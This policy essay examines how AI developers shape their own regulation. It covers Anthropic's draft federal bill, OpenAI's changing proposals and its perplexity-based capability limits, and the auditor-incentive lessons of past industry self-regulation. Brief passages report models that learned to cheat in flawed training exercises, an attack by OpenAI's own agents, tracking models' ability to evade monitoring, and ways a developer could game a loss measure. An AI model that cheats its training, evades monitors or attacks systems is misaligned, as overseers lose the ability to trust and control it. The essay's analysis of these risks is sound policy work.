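Some people think Anthropic's proposals are too hard on its competitors. Social media users responding to Amodei's December account questioned whether the company's strategy would handicap open-source rivals, whose models anyone can download and modify. EconoTimes cites a warning from the investor David Sacks that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more.

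The thresholds address part of this complaint. Anthropic's June framework sets a computing threshold a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but it exempts smaller companies. The House bill requires every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, however small its revenue, to publish a report on each new model and to report serious incidents. It requires audits only of companies that have spent at least $1 billion, which can afford an auditor.

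The complaint is stronger about open-source models themselves. Anthropic sells access to models on its own servers and can switch them off, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people working with them. A government worried about an open model would therefore have to act before its release, while it could let a closed model go on sale and stop it later. Cimino also said that states should be able to regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model, a rule that Anthropic could satisfy but an open-source developer could not. The disadvantage to Anthropic's rivals would be real, but the inability to withdraw a dangerous model is also a real safety problem.

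### The test for other sponsors, applied to Anthropic

Philip Morris and the American Chemistry Council also gave legislators bill language, and the fair way to judge their proposals was to compare their effects with those of existing law and of any stronger law that could have passed. Anthropic's draft deserves the same treatment, with no credit for the company's reputation on safety and no penalty because the company wrote it.

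Compared with existing law, the draft would add federal incident reports, security duties, and outside evaluation with a warning to the government. It would remove the states' power to strengthen their own rules on those subjects, their courts' power to stop a model, and perhaps some of the improvised federal powers that worked quickly in June. Someone who thinks those powers are dangerous could reasonably call the draft an improvement. But it could easily be worse than no bill for someone who mainly fears a catastrophe, because it would make the quickest responses harder and leave the evaluators without standards.

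The evidence suggests that a stronger law than Anthropic's draft was within reach. Six House members from both parties had already sponsored a bill with licensed evaluators and a power to block a model before going to court, and Senate leaders were discussing a similar blocking power. Neither bill had passed, so this is weaker evidence than an enacted law would be, but it does show that Anthropic offered Congress less than Congress was already considering on the two subjects where the company's interests conflict most with the public's. The same criticism applied to the chemical industry's 2015 bill, which improved a good deal before it became law, and Cimino's promised revisions could improve this draft too.

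A draft bill that never passes can still influence what does, because negotiators can see from it what a leading company would accept. According to a Newsquawk (2026) headline, sources told the news outlet Punchbowl that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The headline doesn't indicate whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

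## OpenAI's proposals, from licensing in 2023 to capability limits in 2026

OpenAI asked for strict regulation well before Anthropic did, then asked for less regulation over the next two years. Sam Altman, its chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. Asked what rules he would write, he proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities and audits by independent experts.

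| Date | Document | What OpenAI asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate testimony | A federal agency to license powerful models |
| 22 May 2023 | Company blog post | An international inspectorate, and possibly a cap on how fast capability grows each year |
| 21 August 2024 | Letter against California's SB 1047 | Federal rules instead of state ones |
| 13 March 2025 | Submission to the White House | Voluntary cooperation with the government, and relief from state laws |
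| 8 May 2025 | Senate testimony | No requirement for government approval before release |
| 12 August 2025 | Letter to Governor Newsom | Credit in California for following federal or European rules |
| 22 and 30 November 2026 | Two essays | Limits on capability that developers agree among themselves |

In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI warned that "overly burdensome state laws" would help China. It proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government on security get protection from state rules on frontier models. Two months later, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". A licensing agency like the one he had described in 2023 would presumably have imposed such a requirement.

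### Why the requests shrank

The results of OpenAI's own tests became more worrying, as California's expert panel noted in 2025, so the company probably didn't change its proposals because it saw less danger. It may have come to see regulation as a greater competitive disadvantage, since Chinese developers had turned out to be closer behind than many Americans assumed.

The political climate changed between 2023 and 2025, and Altman's request suited his audience in both years. In 2023 he spoke to senators who wanted to regulate AI. In 2025 he spoke to a committee chaired by Ted Cruz, after President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office.

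But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, before the election. Documents that TIME published in June 2023 show that it had also lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to class its general-purpose models as high-risk. Both facts favour the commercial explanation, because OpenAI supported a licensing agency that no legislature was about to create but resisted legislation that might soon have bound it. Its 2023 testimony was close to what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that don't bind the speaker.

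Internal documents would show why OpenAI changed its position, as they largely did for Philip Morris, but nobody has forced the company to publish them. A legislator can still compare what OpenAI told different governments in the same month. If its position changed only where the politics changed, the reason was probably political, since a change of mind about the evidence should show up everywhere at once.

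### The proposal of November 2026

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Altman presented the first of OpenAI's November essays as a way to further the accord's goals.

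In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text. He proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone was a successor to today's main monitoring method, which is to read a model's written reasoning.

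Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, set out the broader case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that shared human aims, if it was vastly beyond their understanding.

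The 2026 idea of limiting capabilities is closer to the May 2023 blog post than to anything OpenAI asked for in between. The 2023 version relied on an international body that could inspect companies. Neither 2026 essay names an outside verifier or a government overseer, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The 2026 proposal is therefore self-regulation.

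New evidence explains this change better than it explains the earlier ones. By then OpenAI had seen the summer's attack by its own agents, and its models had begun resolving open problems in mathematics. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki expects a similar burst of discoveries in the methods for training AI, perhaps as early as 2027. OpenAI also gave something up. Pachocki acknowledged that his figures would show competitors where the company stood. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", though outsiders can't check how large it was.

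The commercial reading is that a voluntary limit could take the momentum out of the FRONTIER Act and the Senate's blocking power, and that a cap on everyone suits a company worried about falling behind. Three facts would help to separate the readings:

- whether the first limit OpenAI proposes would stop its own next model or sits comfortably beyond it;
- whether it accepts an outside judge of when a developer has reached the limit;
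- whether it supports putting the limit into law, where it could not drop the promise when the political climate changed again.

### Perplexity, the proposed yardstick

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes second, developers reward it for outputs such as good answers and working code. Perplexity measures only the results of pretraining.

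Suppose a test text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 as it predicts each one in turn. The probability of the whole text is the product of these, 0.01. Perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 3.2 equally likely options. A better model that gave the last token 0.4 instead of 0.1 would score about 2.2, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

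Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. OpenAI's test has consisted of the company's own unpublished code since GPT-3.5, which had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. Models began resolving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, though he says he doesn't know what they will be.

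New abilities have tended to appear as the loss falls, so a limit on the loss could apply before anyone knew which abilities to test for. Ordinary tests cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. But the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from the second stage of training. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has wondered whether the shape of the loss curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test uses only a small amount of text.

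### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, then gave three objections to basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table gives the figures from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

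| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

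His second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. Two days earlier, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) had given the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. A developer could also do this more subtly by training its model to treat a particular symbol as a one-in-a-million event. If that symbol made up one in every hundred tokens of the test text, the average loss would rise by about 0.13. A model with a loss of 0.70 would then score 0.83 and look less advanced than the models that began solving open problems.

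The last objection is that developers that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. If a training exercise has a flaw that lets a model score well by cheating, the model learns to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of such exercises, and Kaplan reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This admission reflects badly on his company, which makes it more believable. Larsen and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, share the underlying concern. They think it is plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

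Besides loss, Kaplan would track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators embedded in each company would check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed measuring AI's share of research and the oversight of AI agents.

### Did the rivals correct each other?

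OpenAI had conceded part of the case against its proposal in advance. Pachocki's essay named four weaknesses of the measure he proposed, including the difficulty of comparing companies and its failure to account for later training. Within hours of the essay, commenters on the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) had also raised the objections about gaming and reinforcement learning.

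Kaplan added evidence that no outsider had, namely Anthropic's own losses and its scores for both companies' models. He also corrected an impression of his own company. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that the loss curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, the last well ahead of anything Anthropic sells.

On the same day another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, the threshold in California's SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Some of these models may still reach the threshold in California, which counts later fine-tuning towards the total. But a legislator using the 10²⁶ threshold should now ask each developer which of its models it covers, and the 10²⁵ threshold Anthropic proposed in June looks safer than it did before the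 disclosure.

OpenAI and Anthropic have conflicting interests in how loss is measured. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose OpenAI's system splits 1,000 words into 1,300 tokens and Anthropic's splits them into 1,800. If an OpenAI model had a loss of 0.90 per token, an Anthropic model that predicted the passage exactly as well would have a loss of 0.65, and would appear to have crossed every limit Pachocki discussed. Anthropic thus had a strong reason to look for faults in the proposal, while OpenAI had little reason to look for this one. OpenAI employees replied on the day of the essay that adjusting for this was easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. Larsen and colleagues agree that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test.

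Kaplan's alternative isn't obviously self-serving, because a limit on finished models would first restrict whichever company was ahead, and in September that was Anthropic. The weakness is that Anthropic computes the scores.

OpenAI's fullest public response since then is Pachocki's interview with MIT Technology Review, published on 7 December, in which he repeated that "We must establish a stopping point." The Rupture Brief's account of the interview includes no answer to Kaplan's figures.

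On other questions the two companies have the same bias, and the theory of several advisers predicts that a second adviser then adds little. Both want federal law to displace at least some state laws. Both would gain if slower progress at the frontier gave smaller rivals less chance to overtake them, although a common limit would also let those rivals catch up. Neither has much reason to tell Congress that developers' agreements are a poor substitute for a statute, so legislators have to hear that from state attorneys general, safety groups and companies further behind. Kaplan did raise the need for outside evaluators, though the companies' shared interest might have kept him from doing so. Anthropic had already accepted such evaluators for itself, so a rule requiring them would now burden its rivals more.

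### What each side pays

In lobbying reports filed with Congress, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million. For companies of their size, these sums are almost no evidence of what either believes.

The campaign donations are much larger. Filings with the Federal Election Commission show that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee supporting President Trump. They also gave about $25 million that year to Leading the Future, a committee that wants a single national framework for AI in place of state laws. The committee's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Altman gave $1 million to the president's inaugural fund. These were personal gifts, so OpenAI can fairly say it did not make them.

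Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, is one of the group's leaders. ARI has been willing to criticise bills that Anthropic might like, but a legislator who hears from both ARI and Anthropic should know about the connection.

The Brockmans' donations fit OpenAI's 2025 requests much better than they fit the essay Brockman signed in November 2026. Giving money to defeat the author of a state safety law helps prevent binding rules, though it is compatible with a voluntary limit among companies. The committees' year-end filings, due on 31 January 2027, will show whether he has started funding candidates who would write such a limit into law.

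## What the cases have in common and how to test a new proposal

The table covers ten rules that the people they would bind wrote, shaped or backed. The last two are still proposals.

| Rule | Who wrote it | What the author or backer stood to gain | Who could check compliance | What a breach cost | Stronger rule displaced? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | University scientists, then the NIH | Freedom to continue their research | The NIH and some cities | Loss of federal funding | Perhaps: bills covering industry failed | Good, though the hazard proved small |
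| INPO inspections, 1979 | Nuclear utilities | Public tolerance of nuclear power | INPO's inspectors and the NRC | Shame before peers, dearer insurance, at worst an NRC shutdown | No | Much better safety record, cause unproven |
| CFC treaty, 1987 | Governments, with DuPont's support | A market for substitutes | Governments | Penalties under national law | For a time | Good, after governments tightened it |
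| Responsible Care, 1989 | Chemical makers' association | A better reputation | Nobody outside until 2005 | Expulsion, which never happened | Not for long | Probably fewer accidents, no less pollution |
| Tobacco Control Act, 2009 | Congress, on terms negotiated with Philip Morris and health groups | A better image and a protected market lead | The FDA | Federal penalties | Unclear | Modest gain |
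| Lautenberg Act, 2016 | Senate sponsors, after consulting industry and others | Fewer state rules, more trust in its products | The EPA | Federal penalties | Some state powers | Better than the old law, but courts and officials are undoing its rules |
| White House AI commitments, 2023 | The companies and the White House | Goodwill | Nobody | Bad publicity | Unclear | Average score of 53% |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Legislators, close to Anthropic's requests | Rivals bound to existing practice | The state, mostly from developers' reports | Up to $1 million per violation | Perhaps: legislators removed audits | Too early to judge |
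| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Anthropic | Relief from state laws and sudden federal orders | Evaluators that developers choose | A court order, if catastrophe is imminent | Weaker than the FRONTIER Act | Proposal only |
| OpenAI's capability limits, 2026 | OpenAI | A brake on rivals, perhaps on legislation | Nobody named | Nothing specified | Could slow the FRONTIER Act | Proposal only |

Only seven of these rules have any record, which is too few to prove a pattern. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so seven cases can't show which condition affected the results. The cases are also famous, picked by hand, and mostly American. An industry that wrote a dull rule and never had a disaster leaves little for historians to study. Luck affected the results too. The recombinant DNA guidelines would look good today even if they had been much worse, because the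 organisms turned out to be mostly harmless.

Given those warnings, the first column is the least useful for predicting the result. Industry wrote both INPO's system and Responsible Care entirely, and they turned out very differently.

### What went with good results and poor ones

INPO sent inspectors from outside the company, while Responsible Care's members graded themselves for more than a decade. But outside verification isn't enough if the verifier checks the wrong thing. When auditors later inspected chemical companies, they checked that the companies had processes for setting goals, and researchers found no effect on pollution or accidents.

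The best evidence on verification comes from a different industry, because researchers there could assign the conditions at random. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure pollution during three visits a year and report to the state. On paper, auditors needed recertification every two years, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system for two years. Under this system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat 20% of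 the readings without warning. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Audits often sold for less than it cost to take the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

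The experiment also bears on penalties. In a separate arm, retired officials roughly doubled the number of government inspections, from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the policy report on the experiment, gives preliminary results showing that the regulator cited the plants for more violations but that pollution did not fall significantly. The economists think the inspections were still several steps away from any threat of punishment. Peach Bottom fits this explanation, since INPO's inspectors complained for more than two years and the owner changed course only after the NRC closed the plant. An industry's own inspectors seem to need a regulator behind them that is willing to act on what they find.

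The risk that one company's failure will hurt the others helps explain why companies set up such schemes, but not why they obey them. Nuclear utilities and chemical makers both feared being judged by their worst member, but only the utilities gave outsiders the job of finding it. Frontier developers probably share this risk to some extent, because the attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 led to calls for stricter rules on all of them.

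Rules that could change did better than fixed ones, although the power to change a rule does little if nobody has to use it. Governments turned the CFC treaty from a 50% cut into a phase-out within three years. The FDA has had the power to ban menthol cigarettes since 2009 but has never done so, because Congress set no deadline and delay suited the manufacturers. The Lautenberg Act deals with delay better because a missed deadline returns power to the states, so the industry has a reason to want the EPA to finish on time.

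The 1965 cigarette law did the most lasting harm because it paired a weak federal warning with a bar on state advertising rules. A weak rule is a much smaller mistake if it leaves others free to adopt stronger ones.

### Six checks, in order

Staff can do the first two checks from published texts. The others need the sponsor's cooperation or outside help, so it makes sense to leave them until a proposal has passed the first two.

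1. Compare the text with the law that would apply without it, including state laws that are not yet in force. Illinois will not require audits until January 2028, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains, so a federal law that overrode them in 2027 would end the experiment before it started. The comparison can also count in a proposal's favour. Illinois lets developers redact the audit report before the state sees it and gives the state no explicit right to the full version, so a federal agency with that right would be an improvement. For preemption, Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, proposes that an override should be about as wide as the federal rules that replace state law. A bill with federal whistleblower protection could override state whistleblower laws for AI, for example, but not state rules on self-driving cars.

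2. Compare it with the strongest rival bill that could pass. Summaries hide the differences, since "independent evaluation" describes both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act. Staff should ask who chooses the evaluator, who can reject one, and who can act on the report. If there is no rival bill, a state attorney general or a safety group can usually write one.

3. Ask which clauses the sponsor would fight to keep. Staff can propose deleting each clause and watch the reaction. Days after its draft leaked, Anthropic offered to rework the preemption clause and reconsider the damage thresholds. It was firmer about judges, who it said should apply "a meaningful standard", according to the post that Mowshowitz reprinted. Companies can also pretend to value a clause so that they can trade it away, so their past requests are a better guide. Anthropic has argued since 2024 for limits on what officials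 can do on their own authority before a disaster, which suggests that the judge matters to it more than the thresholds do.

4. Ask for the data behind each factual claim. If a company says that outside testing would delay its models by months, staff can ask how long each past test took. They should first ask whether the company has the figures, because silence is informative only from someone who has something to report. A company that has them and won't share them has probably found them unhelpful. Security can justify withholding data from the public, but seldom from an official with clearance.

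5. Find an adviser with the opposite interest on that clause. The right adviser changes from clause to clause. A start-up knows where a spending threshold would hurt, and a state attorney general knows which investigations an override would stop. Opposition to the sponsor in public is a good sign. In the week that Trahan released her June draft, ARI was running advertisements in her home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call. Staff should also ask who funds the adviser.

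6. Check who can tighten the rule, and when it expires. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, who said that a Congress that overrides state laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". The override is the part that most needs an expiry date. Bullock suggests two years, since even three may be too long in AI. Three years before he wrote, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. The June draft had a three-year limit on its override, and the FRONTIER Act has none.

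A proposal can fail a check and still deserve support. The Lautenberg Act took power from the states but was probably still better than the law it replaced. Staff can use a failed check to identify which clause to redraft.

### The checks applied to an invented clause

Suppose a developer sends a committee this clause:

> Each large frontier developer shall engage an independent evaluator every year. The developer may pay the evaluator, provided that the payment does not depend on the evaluator's findings. No State may regulate the engagement or payment of evaluators.

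The condition on payment sounds fair. Anthropic's draft has a similar one, as Stanciuc reports, and so does the FRONTIER Act.

Compared with existing law, the clause brings annual evaluation forward from 2028 and extends it beyond Illinois. But it also stops Illinois and every other state from acting against evaluators who are too lenient with their clients. The FRONTIER Act is stronger because evaluators would need a licence, which the government could revoke. It would also have the GAO, Congress's auditing office, monitor whether there are enough evaluators, according to PolicyRisk's bill summary.

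Staff could find out what the sponsor would fight for by suggesting that an agency assign the evaluators. A company that accepts the payment condition but resists assignment probably cares most about choosing its evaluator. It would have trouble calling assignment unworkable, since Anthropic itself suggested assigning highly rated evaluators at random in high-stakes cases in its June framework.

The committee can next ask the company which evaluators it has hired, what it paid them, what access they had, and which ones it didn't hire again. Little of this is public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits, says that developers usually hire evaluators under confidential contracts and sometimes don't name them in published reports. Most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Former evaluators could tell the committee more, especially any that lost a contract after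 an unwelcome report. But evaluators also have a stake in the advice they give, because every audit requirement brings them business.

The payment condition still leaves an evaluator with a financial reason to please the developer. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $500,000 a year from one developer, which has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each year. The evaluator can expect nine more years of work. If an unwelcome report cuts this year's chance of renewal to 50%, the evaluator can expect only five. Honesty then costs it four years' profit, or $2 million, even though its fee doesn't depend on its findings. An agency could repeat some evaluations and bar any evaluator it caught lying. But if this developer were the evaluator's only client, a false report would still be more profitable on average unless the agency repeated more than 44% of evaluations. If the agency assigned evaluators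 at random, the developer's opinion would no longer affect the evaluator's income, and occasional repeats would be enough.

The last check finds that nobody could strengthen the clause except Congress, and that its ban on state rules would last indefinitely. A redraft could read:

> (a) Every two years the Center for AI Standards and Innovation shall assign each large frontier developer an evaluator chosen at random from the licensed evaluators that have the necessary skills and no conflict of interest. (b) The Center shall set a fee in advance, and each developer shall pay it into a common fund. The Center shall pay evaluators from the fund at a flat rate that covers the full cost of the work. (c) Each year the Center shall select at least two evaluations at random and have a second evaluator repeat them. It shall publish any material disagreement and revoke the licence of any evaluator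 that misreported or withheld results. (d) The Center shall review the fee, the licensing requirements and the number of repeats every year, and may strengthen them. (e) A State may set further requirements for evaluators.

If the bill can't pass without overriding state law, paragraph (e) could instead bar only state rules on evaluators' fees. The bar would last two years, or end sooner if the Center missed a yearly review.

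Paragraphs (a) to (c) copy most of the Gujarat system. Duflo and colleagues tested its parts only as a package, so a committee that kept the flat fee but dropped the assignment could not count on the same result. The redraft leaves out any limit on consecutive years because Gujarat already had one and it hadn't stopped the false reports. It also requires two repeats a year instead of one in five, because one in five would mean only a single repeat under a law that covers about five developers.

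The danger of an AI model is harder to measure than pollution. Two competent evaluators can disagree in good faith about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so paragraph (c) punishes concealment but only requires disagreements to be published. Skilled evaluators are also scarce, and a lottery among three firms offers little randomness. Under ARI's arrangement, each developer has one evaluator that it chooses and one that the government assigns. This would make better use of evaluators who already know a company's systems and let the public see how often the two agree.

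### Technical staff who work for the legislature

A legislator with two policy assistants can't run these checks on a 269-page bill. When the best-informed party has a stake in the answer, a committee needs technical advice from a source like the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995. A board with equal numbers from each party approved OTA's studies, advisory panels that included industry commented on them, and its reports set out options without choosing one. In a 1984 OTA paper, the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was a remote prospect. The Pentagon, which was promoting missile defence at the time, wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA stood by it.

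OTA had no such protection against Congress itself. In 1995 the new Republican majority, which was cutting the budget, ended OTA's funding of about $20 million a year. Critics had complained that OTA's reports took too long. That would be a bigger problem for AI, because a two-year study would describe models that are no longer used. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could bring the office back by funding it again.

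The nearest thing today is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. It can get information that private evaluators rarely get. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes government institutes testing models with access to their written reasoning and to the developer's internal documents. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and the Washington Examiner reports that the June draft would have written it into law and had it license auditors. Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the Secretary of Commerce would also decide whether to act against a model, so a committee that asked CAISI whether the Secretary was ignoring a danger would be asking the Secretary's own staff.

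*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a separate non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Such a body could pay more than the civil service does, and higher pay has also helped INPO to recruit. But the precedent has a relevant gap, because even after Enron, Congress left companies free to choose and pay their own auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

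Government expertise was also among the remedies that Wei and colleagues recommended, along with independent funding for researchers and stronger transparency rules.

### Publishing who drafted what

Federal lobbying reports show how much a company spent and which issues it raised, but not the wording it supplied. The public learned about the chemical industry's copy of the 2015 bill from a file's properties, and about Anthropic's draft from a leak. A company might prefer this secrecy because it can then publicly criticise a bill it is privately helping, as Philip Morris did.

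The leak of Anthropic's draft is a small test of what disclosure does. Congressional offices already had the draft, and nobody had objected publicly. Within four days of its publication, critics had found the main faults, at no expense to Congress, and the company had promised changes. This was partly because of the company's reputation, since a draft from a firm that nobody expected to favour regulation might have caused less anger. Anthropic has so far only promised new wording.

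A disclosure rule could require a bill's sponsor to publish any draft text received from outside, with a list of the changes each organisation requested and the sponsor accepted. The European Parliament already makes the members who lead on a bill list the outside bodies that gave them input, but not what those bodies asked for. Companies could avoid a rule about documents by dictating a clause over the telephone, but the rule would still cover complete drafts, which matter most because an overworked office can introduce them unchanged.

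### Open comment

Obernolte and Trahan published their June draft to collect reactions before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). They also opened a public inbox for comments. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act narrowed the override, as critics had asked, but dropped its time limit. Without a published list of requests, outsiders can't tell who asked for which change.

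The White House did the opposite with its voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It gave an outline to a handful of technology companies and no details to the public, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right wrote to demand the details, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued. Nobody outside those companies could point out faults in the framework before it took effect.

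Open comment is vulnerable to high volume. Nearly all the comments on the FDA's menthol ban were form letters, which can show how well someone organised a campaign but give an agency little information about menthol. Reading long bills has become easier, though. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person going through all 269 pages of the June draft in about a week with the help of Claude Fable. A small group that could never have afforded a legal team can now send a committee detailed objections, but so can anyone who wants to overwhelm the committee.

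### The danger of too much distrust

Companies may stop talking if every contact brings publicity and suspicion. This objection is serious because some of the most useful evidence in these cases came from interested parties, such as Roy Curtiss on weakened bacteria and Jared Kaplan on flawed training exercises. INPO's secrecy, whatever its faults, exists partly to protect such candour. As the example of cheap talk showed, a legislator who completely ignores a biased adviser does worse than one who listens and allows for the bias.

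A company has no good reason to keep its draft clauses secret, since their only purpose is to become public law. But legislators can take test results, security details and reports of near misses in confidence, through technical staff who can judge them. Legislators should also avoid punishing candour, because if a committee uses one developer's admission against it and leaves its silent competitors alone, the next developer will keep quiet. A law that requires the same report from every developer removes most of that problem, because developers that disclose problems no longer stand out.
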